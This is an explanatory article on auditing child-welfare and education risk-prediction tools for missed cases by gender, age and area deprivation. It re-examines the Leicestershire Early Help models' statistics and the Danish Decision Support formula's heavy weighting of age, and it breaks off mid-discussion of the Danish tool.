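# Fairness audits of public risk prediction tools for children and young people: missed cases by gender, age and area deprivation

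## How risk scores work and what counts as a missed case

Predictive risk tools for children are statistical models that public bodies run on records they already hold to identify the children and young people most likely to need help or come to harm. Child protection agencies use them on referrals, councils on linked family records, and schools and colleges on student data to predict who may drop out. A fairness audit checks whether a tool's mistakes affect some groups more than others, comparing girls with boys, toddlers with teenagers, and children in poor neighbourhoods with those in better-off ones.

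In Britain, predictive tools spread while councils were losing staff and money. The University of Bristol's undated article *The (problematic) rise of predictive analytics in children's social care* links their adoption to those pressures and to a series of official reviews of child deaths in which services had failed to identify children at risk. It cites a study that found 53 UK councils using predictive systems to flag families at risk of debt, homelessness, ill health or future mistreatment of children. In *Ethics Review of Machine Learning in Children's Social Care*, Leslie, Holmes and colleagues (2020) considered whether such systems should be used in this work at all, and named austerity, unready organisations and cycles of poverty and discrimination as conditions that might make them unjustifiable. England now has non-statutory guidance, the Department for Education's *Artificial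 intelligence (AI) in social care*, published on 20 November 2026.

### From records to a list

Risk scores are built in much the same way everywhere. For example, *Identifying Early Help Referrals For Local Authorities With Machine Learning* (Lima Neto, Bailiss and colleagues, 2023) used 14,360 anonymised records from Leicestershire County Council in the English Midlands. The records covered under-18s whom the council had assessed for Early Help, the support that English councils offer families before problems reach the level of child protection. The label, meaning the recorded outcome that the model learns to predict, was the council's decision in each case: Early Help support (33% of the records), some lighter action (57%) or no action (10%). A label of this kind records what an agency did, which may differ from what the child needed.

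The inputs were mostly educational, such as absence, exclusions and free school meals. The team trained its models on 70% of the records and tested them on the rest. For each young person, a trained model estimates the probability of the outcome as a number between 0 and 1. Someone still has to choose the threshold, the cut-off at which a score is high enough to act on.

The default threshold is 0.5. At that setting, a logistic regression (a standard model that adds up weighted inputs and converts the total into a probability) identified only 16% of the young people who had received Early Help. The researchers lowered the threshold to 0.25, where they found the best balance between catching cases and avoiding false alarms, and the share rose to 82%. In a group of 1,000 young people, about 331 of whom had received Early Help, this change would increase the number flagged from roughly 105 to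 roughly 720. The additions would include some 220 young people who had received Early Help and about 400 who had not.

A threshold therefore contains a judgement about how bad each kind of mistake is, even when nobody has made that judgement aloud. Suppose a child's risk is *r*. Leaving the child off the list costs, on average, *r* times the harm of a missed case. Putting the child on it costs (1 − *r*) times the harm of a false alarm. Flagging is the better choice whenever

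*r* ≥ (harm of a false alarm) / (harm of a false alarm + harm of a missed case).

If the probabilities are accurate, using a threshold of 0.25 amounts to treating a missed case as three times as bad as a false alarm. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018), which uses mainly American court data, gives a general version of this relationship that includes the benefits of correct decisions.

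Many programmes don't choose a cut-off score. They rank everyone by score and take people from the top until their places are full, so the threshold depends on their budget.

### The four outcomes, and the rates that auditors build from them

Once a threshold is set, every child falls into one of four groups. A true positive (TP) is a child who had the outcome and was flagged by the tool. A false negative (FN), or missed case, is a child who had the outcome but was not flagged. A false positive (FP), or false alarm, is a child who was flagged but did not have the outcome. Every other child is a true negative (TN).

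In an invented town, the northern and southern districts each have 1,000 children, 100 of whom need help. The tool flags 80 of those 100 in the north and 62 in the south. It also flags 120 northern and 88 southern children who do not need help. Every error rate in the audits comes from counts like these.

| Measure | Formula | North | South |
|---|---|---|---|
| False negative rate (FNR) | FN / (FN + TP) | 20 / 100 = 0.20 | 38 / 100 = 0.38 |
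| Recall, equal to 1 − FNR | TP / (TP + FN) | 80 / 100 = 0.80 | 62 / 100 = 0.62 |
| False positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | 120 / 900 = 0.13 | 88 / 900 = 0.10 |
| False omission rate | FN / (FN + TN) | 20 / 800 = 0.025 | 38 / 850 = 0.045 |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 80 / 200 = 0.40 | 62 / 150 = 0.41 |

The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of children in need of help whom the tool did not flag. The false omission rate is the share of unflagged children who needed help. Precision is the share of flagged children who needed help, so it is a poor guide to missed cases. A social worker in this town who followed up every flag would find about four in ten justified in both districts, but would not learn from this that the tool misses children in need almost twice as often in the southern district as in the other.

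Chance can also produce a gap between two groups. The usual check, which Lima Neto and colleagues also applied, is a two-sample z-test. It estimates how often a gap at least as large as the observed one would occur if the two true rates were equal. If 20 of 100 children in need are missed in one district and 38 of 100 in another, the estimate is about one time in 200. If each district had only 20 children in need, with 4 missed in one and 8 in the other, it would be about one time in six, so the test can fail to detect a large disparity when groups are small.

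The AUC, a common measure that needs no threshold, is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen child with the outcome above a randomly chosen child without it. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Developers like to report the AUC because it summarises the whole ranking in one figure, but it does not measure how many children a tool misses in use. On the Leicestershire test records, the Early Help model ranked children weakly, with an AUC of 0.63, but its recall was 0.83 because the threshold was so low.

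*Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026) describes an audit of a child alert system in Latin America. The auditors advised its operators to show caseworkers the detection rate, also called recall, instead of the ROC curve, from which the AUC is calculated. The detection rate was 73%. The event occurred for about 3 in every 1,000 children, so among 100,000 children the tool would miss roughly 80 of 300 cases, a figure caseworkers can understand.

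### One threshold, different base rates

The gap between north and south could mean that the tool works badly for southern children, but FNRs can also differ when every score is right.

Suppose a tool gives each child a risk score of either 60% or 20% and flags those who score above 50%. The scores are accurate for everyone, so 60% of children with the higher score turn out to need help, as do 20% of those with the lower score. Among 1,000 older children, 500 have the higher score and 500 the lower, so 300 + 100 = 400 need help. The tool flags the 300 and misses the 100, giving a false negative rate (FNR) of 100/400 = 0.25. Among 1,000 younger children, 200 have the higher score and 800 the lower, so 120 + 160 = 280 need help. The tool misses 160 of them, giving an FNR of 160/280 = 0.57.

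The base rate, the share of a group that has the outcome, is 40% for the older children and 28% for the younger. Younger children who have the outcome are more likely to appear to be at only modest risk, so a single threshold for both groups misses a larger share of them. Precision is 60% for both groups, so an auditor who looked only at precision would pass the tool. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Alexandra Chouldechova, 2017) proves the general result that when base rates differ, an imperfect tool with equal precision must have unequal false positive or false negative rates.

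The same pattern appears in real data from Broward County, Florida. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* analyses records in which police rearrested 21% of black defendants and 12% of white defendants for violent offences. The estimated risk scores ranked people about equally well within each group, with AUCs of 0.76 and 0.75, but a single threshold gave black defendants a much higher false positive rate. The paper concludes that error rates like these are more informative about how risk is spread within each group than about the quality of the decisions.

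That conclusion needs some care when applied to children's services rather than courts, because a group's risk scores depend on how much the records contain as well as on its base rate. Imagine 1,000 children who have recently moved into the area, 400 of whom need help. Their files are so thin that the model gives each of them the group average, 40%. These scores are calibrated, meaning that among children with a given score, the stated share has the outcome. But a 50% threshold flags none of these children, so it misses all 400 who need help. That is an FNR of 1, compared with 0.25 for the older children in the previous example, who had the same base rate.

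A gap in FNR may come from different base rates, less information about one group, or scores that are wrong for that group. An auditor can begin to separate these causes by checking calibration and AUC for each group, but the missed children go without help whatever the cause. The case for a single threshold also assumes that a mistake does equal harm whoever suffers it, and that the label is accurate.

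### Why auditors of helping services look first at missed cases

Much of the usual reasoning about which rate to compare comes from Aequitas, an open-source audit toolkit that a University of Chicago group released in May 2018. The paper that introduced it, *Aequitas* (Saleiro, Kuester and colleagues, 2018), sorts public programmes by what happens to the people selected. Auditors should compare false positives if the result is a punishment, such as detention or a fine, because the people wronged are those selected by mistake. They should compare false negatives if the result is help, because the people wronged are those left out. A later textbook chapter, *Bias and Fairness* (Rodolfa, Saleiro and Ghani), uses food aid as its example. The false negative rate (FNR) is the probability that the programme misses a family that needs the aid, and the false omission rate is the share of families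 without the aid that needed it.

Choosing between the false negative rate and the false omission rate is difficult, and the group changed its advice. In one of the 2018 case studies, a large American city wanted to offer preventive support to people who kept returning to the criminal justice system. It had 150 places for around 400,000 people. Saleiro and colleagues argued that equal false negative rates were not an appropriate goal with so few places, so they compared false omission rates instead. They found a rate of 6% for people aged 18 to 25 and 3% for those aged 36 to 55, and they counted this gap as a bias in the model.

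*Case Study* (2020), the group's account of what appears to be the same project at the Los Angeles City Attorney's office, has figures that confirm the first half of that argument. Of 415,614 people, 18,374 came back within six months. Even if all 150 people on the list had been among them, it would have missed more than 99% of those who came back. The list included 109 of them, so the overall FNR was 99.4%, and the rate for any sizeable group is bound to be close to 100%.

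The false omission rate is no more useful here. Without any programme, 4.42% of these people would count as missed, and filling the 150 places lowers that only to 4.40%. When a programme is this small, each group's false omission rate is almost exactly its base rate, and no choice of 150 people could make the groups' rates equal. The gap between younger and older adults in the 2018 audit was therefore almost entirely a difference in how often they came back. The 2020 paper calls false omission rate parity "not meaningful" for a programme of this size and compares recall instead. Recall contains the same information as the FNR, but the ratio between groups is easier to see. If a list reaches 0.4% of the people in need in one group and 0.8% in another, the FNRs are 0.996 and 0.992, which look equal, but the recall figures show that people in need in the first group are half as likely to get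 a place.

The false omission rate still has one practical advantage in larger programmes. Help may prevent the outcome the tool predicted, which makes a correct flag look like a false alarm. Rodolfa and colleagues point out that need is often easier to measure among people who received no help.

This reasoning assumes that a false alarm does no harm to the person flagged. That was plausible in the Los Angeles project, since the office would act on its plans only for people who returned. It is much less plausible when a flag on a family leads to a visit from a social worker. Children's services can do harm with a risk score by failing to offer help to a child who needs it, or by subjecting a family to unwarranted scrutiny. The foreword to the review by Leslie and colleagues lists "unwanted intrusion into family life" among the objections of the tools' opponents. Lowering the threshold for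 a flag reduces the first harm and increases the second. An audit that reports only missed cases covers only the first, though that is the right one to start with for a service whose purpose is to help.

### When the tool predicts success

*Fairness Theatre* (2026), a study of an early warning system at a college, describes two students to illustrate the harms of flagging someone wrongly and of missing someone who needs help. One is nineteen and the first in her family to attend college. The tool flags her largely because of her postal code, funding source and family background, although she is managing well. The flag takes up one of an adviser's few slots, and she feels judged as not belonging. The other is an international student in his first semester who is struggling with coursework in his third language, and the tool does not flag him.

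Many audits would count the second student as a false negative. The labels can be reversed here because the model estimates each student's chance of success. If "positive" means "will succeed", a student who is predicted to succeed but then fails is a false positive. The published false positive rate is then the share of struggling students whom the college misses, and the false omission rate, in the sense used above, is one minus the published precision. The column headed "false negative rate" gives the share of students who were doing fine but were sent an adviser.

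Some child welfare tools also predict a good outcome. *The Pursuit of Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), for example, examines a classifier that predicts whether a child's return from care to the family will succeed. Readers therefore need to check which outcome each developer coded as positive before comparing tools. From here on, a missed case means a child or student who had the bad outcome, or needed the help, and whom the tool did not flag.

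### Measuring the deprivation of an area

Children's records usually include gender and age but not family income, so English audits tend to use neighbourhood income instead. The standard measure is the Income Deprivation Affecting Children Index (IDACI), the proportion of children aged 0 to 15 in a small area who live in income-deprived families. The latest edition, in *English indices of deprivation 2025* (2025), covers 33,755 areas with about 1,500 residents each. Its income measure counts low income after housing costs, according to Leicester City Council's *Indices of Deprivation 2025*. In the London borough of Tower Hamlets, 71.3% of children live in income-deprived households, compared with 23.4% in rural areas as a whole. New data and methods make the 2025 figures hard to compare with those in earlier audits.

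The index describes areas, not individuals. According to the statistical release, it cannot identify deprived people, and many deprived people live in areas that are not deprived. A comparison by IDACI will therefore tend to understate a gap between poor and better-off children. Suppose a tool misses 40% of the children in need from income-deprived families and 20% of the rest. The FNR is 0.30 in an area where half of the children in need come from income-deprived families, and 0.22 in an area where one in ten do. The gap between the two areas is 8 percentage points, although the gap between the two groups of children is 20.

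## Leicestershire's Early Help models

The study of Early Help decisions in Leicestershire is one of the few audits that compare missed cases by gender, age and area deprivation, and it publishes enough detail for readers to check its conclusions. Lima Neto and colleagues posted it as a preprint in 2023, and the *Journal of Computational Social Science* published it in 2024. They concluded that their models showed bias by age and school attendance, but not by gender or area deprivation (IDACI). The age gap is real, though it means something different for a young child than the paper suggests. The data don't support ruling out bias by gender or deprivation, because the groups were too small for the test to detect anything but large gaps.

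### The records

Council staff assessed these children for Early Help between April 2019 and August 2022. The researchers received 15,976 records with 149 features each. About 5% of the values were missing, and another 20% did not apply to the child. For example, the column for being not in education, employment or training (NEET) does not apply to anyone under 16.

The team replaced missing values with zero and dropped every record with more than 30% of its values missing. This removed 1,616 records, a tenth of the dataset, so the audit excluded the children with the least recorded information. It also excluded the 23,420 young people who had not been referred for assessment.

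The team added companion columns with the value 1 wherever a feature did not apply to the child, which increased the number of features to 363. These columns contain a good deal of information about age, so deleting the age column would not have removed this information from the data. A child with no applicable NEET status is under 16, and a child with no applicable attendance record from four years earlier was probably too young for school at the time.

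### Three models, each flagging more than half the children

The team first built a single model to sort children into the council's three categories, but it identified only 46% of the young people who had received Early Help support. They switched to three separate yes-or-no models, each trained to distinguish one decision from the other two. Early Help support is the most intensive of the three categories, and "some action" covers things like group activities, holiday schemes or a referral to an outside organisation.

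After comparing fourteen algorithms, the team used logistic regression for the support and no-action models. For the some-action model they chose gradient boosting, which builds many small decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of the ones before. In the table below, the first column covers the whole file and the others cover the 4,308 children in the test set. The last column, the share of children flagged, is calculated from the others as recall times base rate, divided by precision.

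| Model | Share of children with this decision | Threshold | AUC | Recall | Precision | Share of children flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early Help support | 33% | 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.83 | 0.38 | 72% |
| Some action | 57% | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 73% |
| No action | 10% | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.12 | 55% |

The support model flagged 72% of the children (last column), so its recall of 0.83 is only a small improvement on chance. Flagging 72% of the children at random would reach 72% of those who had received support, with a precision of 33%, compared with 83% and 38% for the model.

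The some-action model adds even less. Flagging every child would give a precision of about 0.57, and the model manages 0.61. (The paper also prints 0.31 for this figure, which must be a slip, since it is far below what flagging everybody would achieve.)

A better algorithm would probably not have helped much. None of the fourteen algorithms had an AUC above 0.633 for Early Help support in validation. The council's triage staff also had referral notes about the family, while the models relied on school records, which may not contain much of the information that decided these cases.

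A threshold low enough to flag 72% of children lowers the false negative rate (FNR) for every group, which tends to narrow the gaps between them. A council with places for only a tenth of the children would need a much higher threshold, where the gaps could be larger or even reversed. The paper reports group rates at only one threshold.

### The false negative rates

The table gives each group's FNR and, in brackets, the number of children in the group who had the outcome. These numbers, not the 4,308, determine how small a difference in FNR a comparison can detect. A dash means the paper gives no result for that comparison.

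| Group | Early Help support | Some action | No action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Girls | 0.191 (577) | 0.216 (1,121) | 0.359 (195) |
| Boys | 0.155 (846) | 0.200 (1,309) | 0.386 (241) |
| Under 7.5 years | – | 0.377 (872) | 0.362 (163) |
| 7.5 to 12.5 years | – | 0.212 (720) | 0.561 (123) |
| Over 12.5 years | – | 0.034 (851) | 0.232 (151) |
| Attendance four years earlier: 50% or less | – | 0.362 (873) | – |
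| Attendance four years earlier: over 50% | – | 0.124 (1,570) | – |
| IDACI class 1 | 0.188 (287) | 0.218 (486) | 0.376 (93) |
| IDACI class 2 | 0.216 (310) | 0.248 (464) | 0.300 (70) |
| IDACI class 3 | 0.129 (256) | 0.212 (542) | 0.406 (about 89) |
| IDACI class 4 | 0.168 (268) | 0.188 (479) | 0.349 (86) |
| IDACI class 5 | 0.159 (302) | 0.180 (472) | 0.414 (94) |

The three columns measure different harms. In the support column, a miss is a missed case in the ordinary sense, meaning a child who received the council's most intensive help but whom the model would not have flagged.

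The no-action model predicts a good outcome, so its harmful error is the false positive, as in tools that predict a student's success. Here, a false positive is a child whom the model marks as needing nothing although the council gave that child help. The model's precision is 0.12, so about 88% of the children it marked as needing nothing had received some help. These roughly 2,100 children make up 54% of the 3,900 who received any help, which is the model's true missed-case rate. The paper does not break this rate down by gender, age or IDACI. The group comparisons in the last column, and the accompanying finding of bias by age, therefore concern the less harmful error.

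The some-action column has a complication of its own, which matters most for the age results.

### Girls and boys

The support model missed 19.1% of the girls who had received Early Help support and 15.5% of the boys. The Z-test that Lima Neto and colleagues used divides this gap by the amount of variation that chance alone would produce:

*z* = (*p*₁ − *p*₂) / √[ *p*(1 − *p*)(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂) ]

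Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two FNRs, *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of children with the outcome, and *p* is the FNR for both groups combined. The model missed about 110 of 577 girls and 131 of 846 boys, so *p* is 0.169 and the denominator is 0.020. The gap of 0.036 is therefore about 1.8 times what chance typically produces. The paper's more exact figure is 1.749, with a *p*-value of 0.080. If the true rates were equal, a gap at least this large would occur about 8% of the time.

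The team's rule was to look for bias when the *p*-value fell below 0.05 and otherwise to conclude that the model had none for that characteristic. That conclusion is wrong because a *p*-value above 0.05 doesn't show that the rates are equal. The *p*-value of 0.080 for gender means that the data would be somewhat surprising if the model missed girls and boys at equal rates, and unequal rates remain quite possible. The 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from −0.4 to +7.6 percentage points, so the model could miss girls very slightly less often than boys or about 50% more often. A gap of zero is within this interval but close to its lower end.

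The test also had modest power (the probability of detecting a gap that exists). With 577 girls and 846 boys, the true gap would have to be about 5.7 points for the test to detect it 80% of the time. If the true gap were the 3.6 points the team observed, the test would miss it more than half the time.

*Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) proposes a better procedure. The auditor first sets the largest gap the service will accept, then tests whether the true gap exceeds it. This distinguishes unacceptable gaps from those that are only detectable. If the council would tolerate a gap of five points, the Leicestershire data cannot show whether the gender gap is larger or smaller than that, so the accurate verdict would have been "undecided".

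The gap may arise because a smaller share of girls than boys in the test set had received Early Help support (30.5% against 35.3%, adding up the three outcomes). A lower base rate can produce such a gap even when every score is right, but the paper gives no calibration or AUC figures by gender that would help to test this explanation. The lower rate might itself arise because staff are slower to recognise girls' difficulties, in which case the audit would undercount the girls the models miss.

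A third gender category, "other", made up 0.4% of the records and had an FNR of 0.33 on the support model, which appears from the group totals to be one missed child out of three. The team sensibly did not test this group. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) calculates how extreme a small group's selection rate must be to count as a significant disparity, and shows that some groups are too small for any rate to be significant. A similar calculation applies to missed cases here. If the true FNR for these three children were the same as for boys, the model would miss at least two of them about 6% of the time, so only missing all three would have been a significant result.

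### Ten comparisons between IDACI classes

The team divided the children into five classes by IDACI and compared every class with every other. Five classes make ten pairs, and three models make thirty tests. Three of them gave a *p*-value below 0.05:

| Model | Classes compared | FNRs | *p*-value | Multiplied by ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early Help support | 2 and 3 | 0.216 and 0.129 | 0.006 | 0.06 |
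| Some action | 2 and 5 | 0.248 and 0.180 | 0.011 | 0.11 |
| Some action | 2 and 4 | 0.248 and 0.188 | 0.025 | 0.25 |

These results indicate possible bias by IDACI in two of the models under the paper's own rule. The paper instead notes that there were no significant differences between "most of the categories" and concludes that the models have no bias on this feature. It applies a looser standard to deprivation than to age, where every pair differed.

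The number of tests is a good reason to discount the three results, although the paper does not use this argument. Each test has a 5% chance of a false positive when there is no true difference, so thirty tests would produce about one and a half on average, and three is not remarkable. If all five classes had the same true FNR, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 among the ten pairs would be a little under 30%. It would be 40% if the tests were independent, but the pairs share classes.

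The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. For ten tests, the level becomes 0.005. Equivalently, one can multiply each *p*-value by ten, as in the last column above. None of the three results remains significant after the correction, though the first comes very close.

Bonferroni is a cautious method, and a single chi-squared test comparing all five classes' rates with their common average is cleaner. The paper's figures give a *p*-value of about 0.08 for both the support and some-action models, and about 0.6 for the no-action model. The first two results are borderline, like the gender result.

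Neither method uses the order of the classes. If deprivation affected the misses, one would expect the FNR to rise or fall steadily from one end to the other. A trend test checks for this with one test per model, instead of ten pairwise tests, which are bad at detecting such a pattern. It gives a *p*-value of about 0.12 for the support model and about 0.02 for the some-action model. In both, the FNR is higher in classes 1 and 2 than in classes 4 and 5, by four percentage points on the support model and five on the some-action model. After a correction for three models, the some-action trend falls just short of significance, so it counts as a hint.

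The presence of siblings in the data weakens all of these results, because the Z-test treats each child as independent. Early Help serves whole families, and the records cover families as well as individuals. Siblings have the same address, so they fall into the same IDACI class, and a model that misses one may well miss the other. If, for illustration, the children came in pairs of siblings and the correlation between misses within a pair was 0.5, the smallest *p*-value in the table would rise from 0.006 to 0.024 before any correction.

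### How large a gap the audit could have found

About 285 children in each class had received Early Help support, on average. Taking 300 for simplicity, and an FNR of around 0.17, the smallest gap that a single Z-test would detect four times in five is

2.8 × √(2 × 0.17 × 0.83 / 300) ≈ 0.086,

or nearly nine percentage points. The 2.8 combines the 1.96 needed for significance with 0.84 for the 80% power. Nine points is the difference between missing 13% of the children in one class and 22% in another, which is about the largest gap in the support column. With the correction for ten comparisons, the detectable gap rises to eleven points.

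A gap of five percentage points would matter to a council, because in a class with 300 such children it would leave 15 more without help. A single test of this size would detect such a gap about 37% of the time, or about 12% with the correction. For the no-action model, with 70 to 94 children in a class, the detectable gap is around 20 points.

The audit ruled out very large differences by area deprivation on the support model, but it was unlikely to detect moderate ones. *Toward Sufficient Statistical Power in Algorithmic Bias Assessment* (2025), which deals with predictions about students, advises researchers who see a small disparity to check the power of their test before concluding that a model has no bias. It also suggests pooling data from several sites, and notes that test sets in higher education research rarely exceed 2,000 records. Leicestershire's test set was twice that size,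 but most of the classes still had fewer than 300 relevant children.

The team could have audited all 14,360 children, not only the 30% in the test set, by using cross-validation, which it had already used to choose its models. Cross-validation trains a model on nine-tenths of the records, scores the remaining tenth, and repeats this until every record has a score from a model that was not trained on it. This would have more than tripled the size of the groups without new data. Detecting a five-point gap four times in five takes nearly 900 children with the outcome in each class, and the full file holds about 4,750 children who had received Early Help support, or 950 in each class.

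### Which IDACI class is the deprived one

The paper defines its five classes by range, from class 1 (0.0 to 0.2) to class 5 (0.8 to 1.0). Taken literally, these ranges imply that at least 80% of children in a class 5 neighbourhood live in income-deprived families.

Class 5 cannot start at an IDACI of 0.8. The average IDACI in the file is 0.13, with a standard deviation of 0.09, so 0.8 is more than seven standard deviations above the average. Whatever the distribution, at most 1.8% of children could be that far from the average, but each of the five classes holds about 20% of the test set. The equal sizes mean that the team ranked the children and cut the ranking into fifths. The team probably ranked only the assessed children, since national fifths would split one county's children this evenly only by coincidence.

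The paper does not give the direction of the ranking, and the usual conventions conflict. The raw IDACI value is a proportion, so a higher number means more deprivation, but in the official ranks, according to *English indices of deprivation 2025*, rank 1 is the most deprived area in England and rank 33,755 is the least. *Deprivation in Leicester 2025*, a dataset on the city next to the county, follows the official ranks and labels the most deprived fifth of areas as quintile 1. A council analyst used to such tables would take "IDACI 1" to mean the poorest areas.

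Class 5 is more likely to be the poorest areas, because the team's feature was the proportion, and ranking it from low to high would put the poorest areas there. If so, the support model missed 15.9% of children in the poorest fifth of areas and 18.8% in the best-off fifth, and the possible trend in the some-action model also favours poorer areas. That would make sense for a model whose inputs include free school meals. If class 1 is the poorest instead, all these differences disadvantage poor children. The audit therefore gives only weak evidence of a difference by deprivation, and the direction of that difference is uncertain.

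### Age

The some-action model missed 37.7% of the children under 7.5 who had received some action, 21.2% of those between 7.5 and 12.5, and 3.4% of those over 12.5. The gap between the youngest and oldest groups is 34 points (95% interval 31 to 38, *z* = 19.5), and it would remain statistically significant after any correction for multiple comparisons and any reasonable allowance for siblings. Children under 7.5 were 36% of those who had received some action and 64% of those the model missed.

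The preprint's discussion section gives rates of 0.38 for children under 7.5 and 0.03 for those aged 7.5 to 12.5, but the second figure is wrong. The results and the significance tests both show that 0.03 is the rate for children over 12.5. The rate for those aged 7.5 to 12.5 is 0.21.

The model produces this gap from a small difference in the records. Children who had received some action were 9.3 years old on average at the time of the decision, and the rest were 8.5. Among the children the model classified correctly, the median age was 12 for those who had received some action and 6 for the others. Little else in the data separates the two groups, so the model relies heavily on age. It exaggerates the council's slight tendency to act more often for older children, and flags almost every teenager.

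Whether this harms young children depends on what happens to a child whom the some-action model does not flag. The label separates children who received "some action" from all others, about three-quarters of whom received Early Help support. A low score therefore mostly means that a child resembles those who received more help. The children the model missed had, by definition, received some action, but if the council used the models together, many of them might have been sent on to something more intensive.

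In a talk in Paris in May 2024, Lima Neto and colleagues proposed using the two models in sequence. The council would first run the support model and offer Early Help support to every child it flags. It would then use the some-action model to decide between lighter help and none for the remaining children. A miss by the some-action model would harm a six-year-old only if the support model had not flagged that child either.

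That is much less likely for a young child than for a teenager, and the paper's age figures roughly bound the difference. The support model correctly left about 945 children in the test set unflagged, and their median age was 14, so at least 470 or so were 14 or older. Of the test-set children who had not received Early Help support, about 1,000 were over 12.5 and about 1,880 were younger. The model therefore left at least 47% of the older group unflagged, and at most 25% of the younger group. Under the two-step procedure, most young children whom the some-action model misses would already have a place on a more intensive programme.

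The children with most to lose from the procedure are probably teenagers who need Early Help support but whom the support model does not flag. The model's scores keep many teenagers who did not receive support off its list, and very likely keep off many who did. The some-action model would then flag nearly all of them in the second step, so a family in need of intensive support would instead get a place on a holiday scheme. How often this would happen is unknown, because the paper reports FNR by age only for the some-action and no-action models, where a miss is more ambiguous. It does not report it for the support model, where a miss more clearly means that a child who needed support was not flagged.

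Attendance is the other characteristic for which the paper reports bias, but this appears to be the age bias again. The feature is a child's school attendance four academic years before the decision, split into 50% or less and more than 50%. The some-action model missed 36.2% of the first group and 12.4% of the second. But among children with a recorded figure, attendance averaged 93%, with a standard deviation of 10 points, so very few of them can have attended half the time or less. About 36% of the children had no figure, in most cases because the feature did not apply to them, and the "low attendance" group also makes up 36% of the children in the comparison. The paper's average attendance figures, 61.5% for children who had received some action and 56% for the rest, are also about what counting every blank as zero would produce. The low-attendance group therefore consists almost entirely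 of children with no record from four years earlier, most of whom were too young for school. It has 873 children, almost the same number as the youngest age band, which has 872.

The attendance result concerns infants, so an auditor who took it at face value might mistakenly design help for persistent truants. The team still treated age and attendance as two separate biases and applied a mitigation algorithm to both at once, which cut the some-action model's overall FNR from 0.21 to 0.15.

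### Since 2024

Lima Neto and colleagues did not present their models as ready for use. They suggested that a council might show the scores beside the case notes during triage, but wrote that it was not justifiable, at least at that stage, to let AI drive referrals or the allocation of help. They were also pursuing further work with the council. The Paris talk listed three aims, which were to study primary and secondary pupils separately, to add more demographic features, and to model families instead of individual children. The first aim relates directly to the age gap, and the last to the sibling problem. No later results on these models appear to have been published.

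The code and a sample of records are public, but the full data are not, because a combination of demographic details could identify a child. So only the team and the council can report the support model's false negative rate by age, say which end of the IDACI classes is more deprived, or rerun the gender and IDACI comparisons on the full data.

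## Denmark's Decision Support tool and the age of the child

Lima Neto and colleagues could report error rates because they had children's records. Hansen, Sinatra and Sekara (2024), in *Failing Our Youngest*, had no records, but they had the full formula of a Danish child protection tool. They used it to score invented children and found that otherwise identical cases got very different scores depending on the child's age.

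Danish councils must assess every notification of concern about a child within 24 hours. In 2019 they received 138,088 notifications about 79,024 children, roughly 6% of the country's children and adolescents. A research team from Aarhus University and VIA University College built a tool called Decision Support to help with this first assessment. It gives each child a risk score from 1 to 10. Social workers in two municipalities, Silkeborg and Hjørring, tried it on 208 cases between November 2018 and February 2019.

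The auditors obtained the formula and some details of the training method through a freedom of information request. They did not get the training data, the code or the results of any evaluation, and the developers declined most of their further requests.

### The outcome the tool predicts

No Danish register records maltreatment directly, so the developers looked at what followed about 120,000 notifications from 2014 and 2015. They labelled a child as maltreated if at least one of these things happened within 180 days:

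- The authorities placed the child in foster care or another home outside the family.
- The authorities received a severe notification, meaning one about physical or sexual abuse of the child, a crime by the child, or substance abuse by a parent.
- The council started a preventive measure, a category that runs from practical or financial help and places in daycare or youth clubs up to foster care.

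Councils decide on placements and preventive measures, so this label, like Leicestershire's, partly reflects what the agency did. Poorer municipalities also start more preventive measures. Some of the qualifying events, such as committing a crime or getting a place in a youth club, can hardly happen to a small child, though daycare places go mainly to small children. The auditors could not establish which preventive measures the developers had counted.

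### The formula

The developers began with about 300 features, including the child's gender and place of residence. They compared a decision tree, a random forest and post-Lasso. All three performed about equally well, so they chose post-Lasso because it was the most transparent. Post-Lasso shrinks the weights of unhelpful features to zero, then fits an ordinary regression on the rest. This left nine features, which did not include gender.

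Each feature enters the formula as its distance from the average, measured in standard deviations. Age, for example, contributes 0.0541 × (age − 9.6308) / 4.8251, and the whole sum starts from 0.1175. Multiplying out the nine terms and collecting the constants gives an equivalent formula that is easier to work by hand. It starts from −0.0354 and adds the following amounts:

| Feature | Added per unit | Equivalent in years of age |
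|---|---|---|
| Age, per year | 0.0112 | 1.0 |
| Each notification in the past 90 days | 0.0116 | 1.0 |
| Each notification in the past 180 days | 0.0327 | 2.9 |
| Notification concerns a crime by the child | 0.0601 | 5.4 |
| Notification concerns physical or sexual abuse | 0.1485 | 13.2 |
| Notification concerns a parent's substance abuse | 0.1020 | 9.1 |
| Each intervention in the past 180 days | 0.0648 | 5.8 |
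| Each placement in the past year | −0.0011 | −0.1 |
| Each placement in the past five years | 0.0279 | 2.5 |

The last column shows how strongly age affects the result. A report that a parent abuses drugs or alcohol changes the result as much as nine additional years of age. Even a report of physical or sexual abuse changes it less than the age difference between a newborn and a 14-year-old.

Three of the auditors' cases show the effect:

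- For a 17-year-old with no history, the sum is −0.0354 + 17 × 0.0112 = 0.155.
- For a newborn with no history, it is −0.0354.
- For a newborn reported because of a parent's substance abuse, it is −0.0354 + 0.1020 + 0.0116 + 0.0327 = 0.111. The last two terms count the report itself as one notification in each period.

The tool then converts this number into a score from 1 to 10. The developers set the cut-offs by dividing the sorted predicted values into ten groups of equal size. Values up to 0.0094 score 1, values between 0.1103 and 0.1312 score 6, values between 0.1450 and 0.1863 score 8, and values above 0.2367 score 10. So the teenager nobody has ever complained about scores 8, the newborn with no history scores 1, and the newborn whose parents abuse drugs or alcohol scores 6.

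### The auditors' example understates the problem

The comparison between the teenager and the newborn needs two corrections. The tool runs only when a notification arrives, so in practice it would never score a teenager with no notification. The auditors also counted the newborn's current notification in both notification totals, although they defined these in their feature list as *prior* notifications.

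The averages in the formula show that the totals exclude the current notification. Every training record was a notification, so if the current one counted, the average total could not be below 1, but the averages are 0.49 for the past 90 days and 0.77 for the past 180. Without the current notification, the newborn's result falls to 0.067 and the score to 4.

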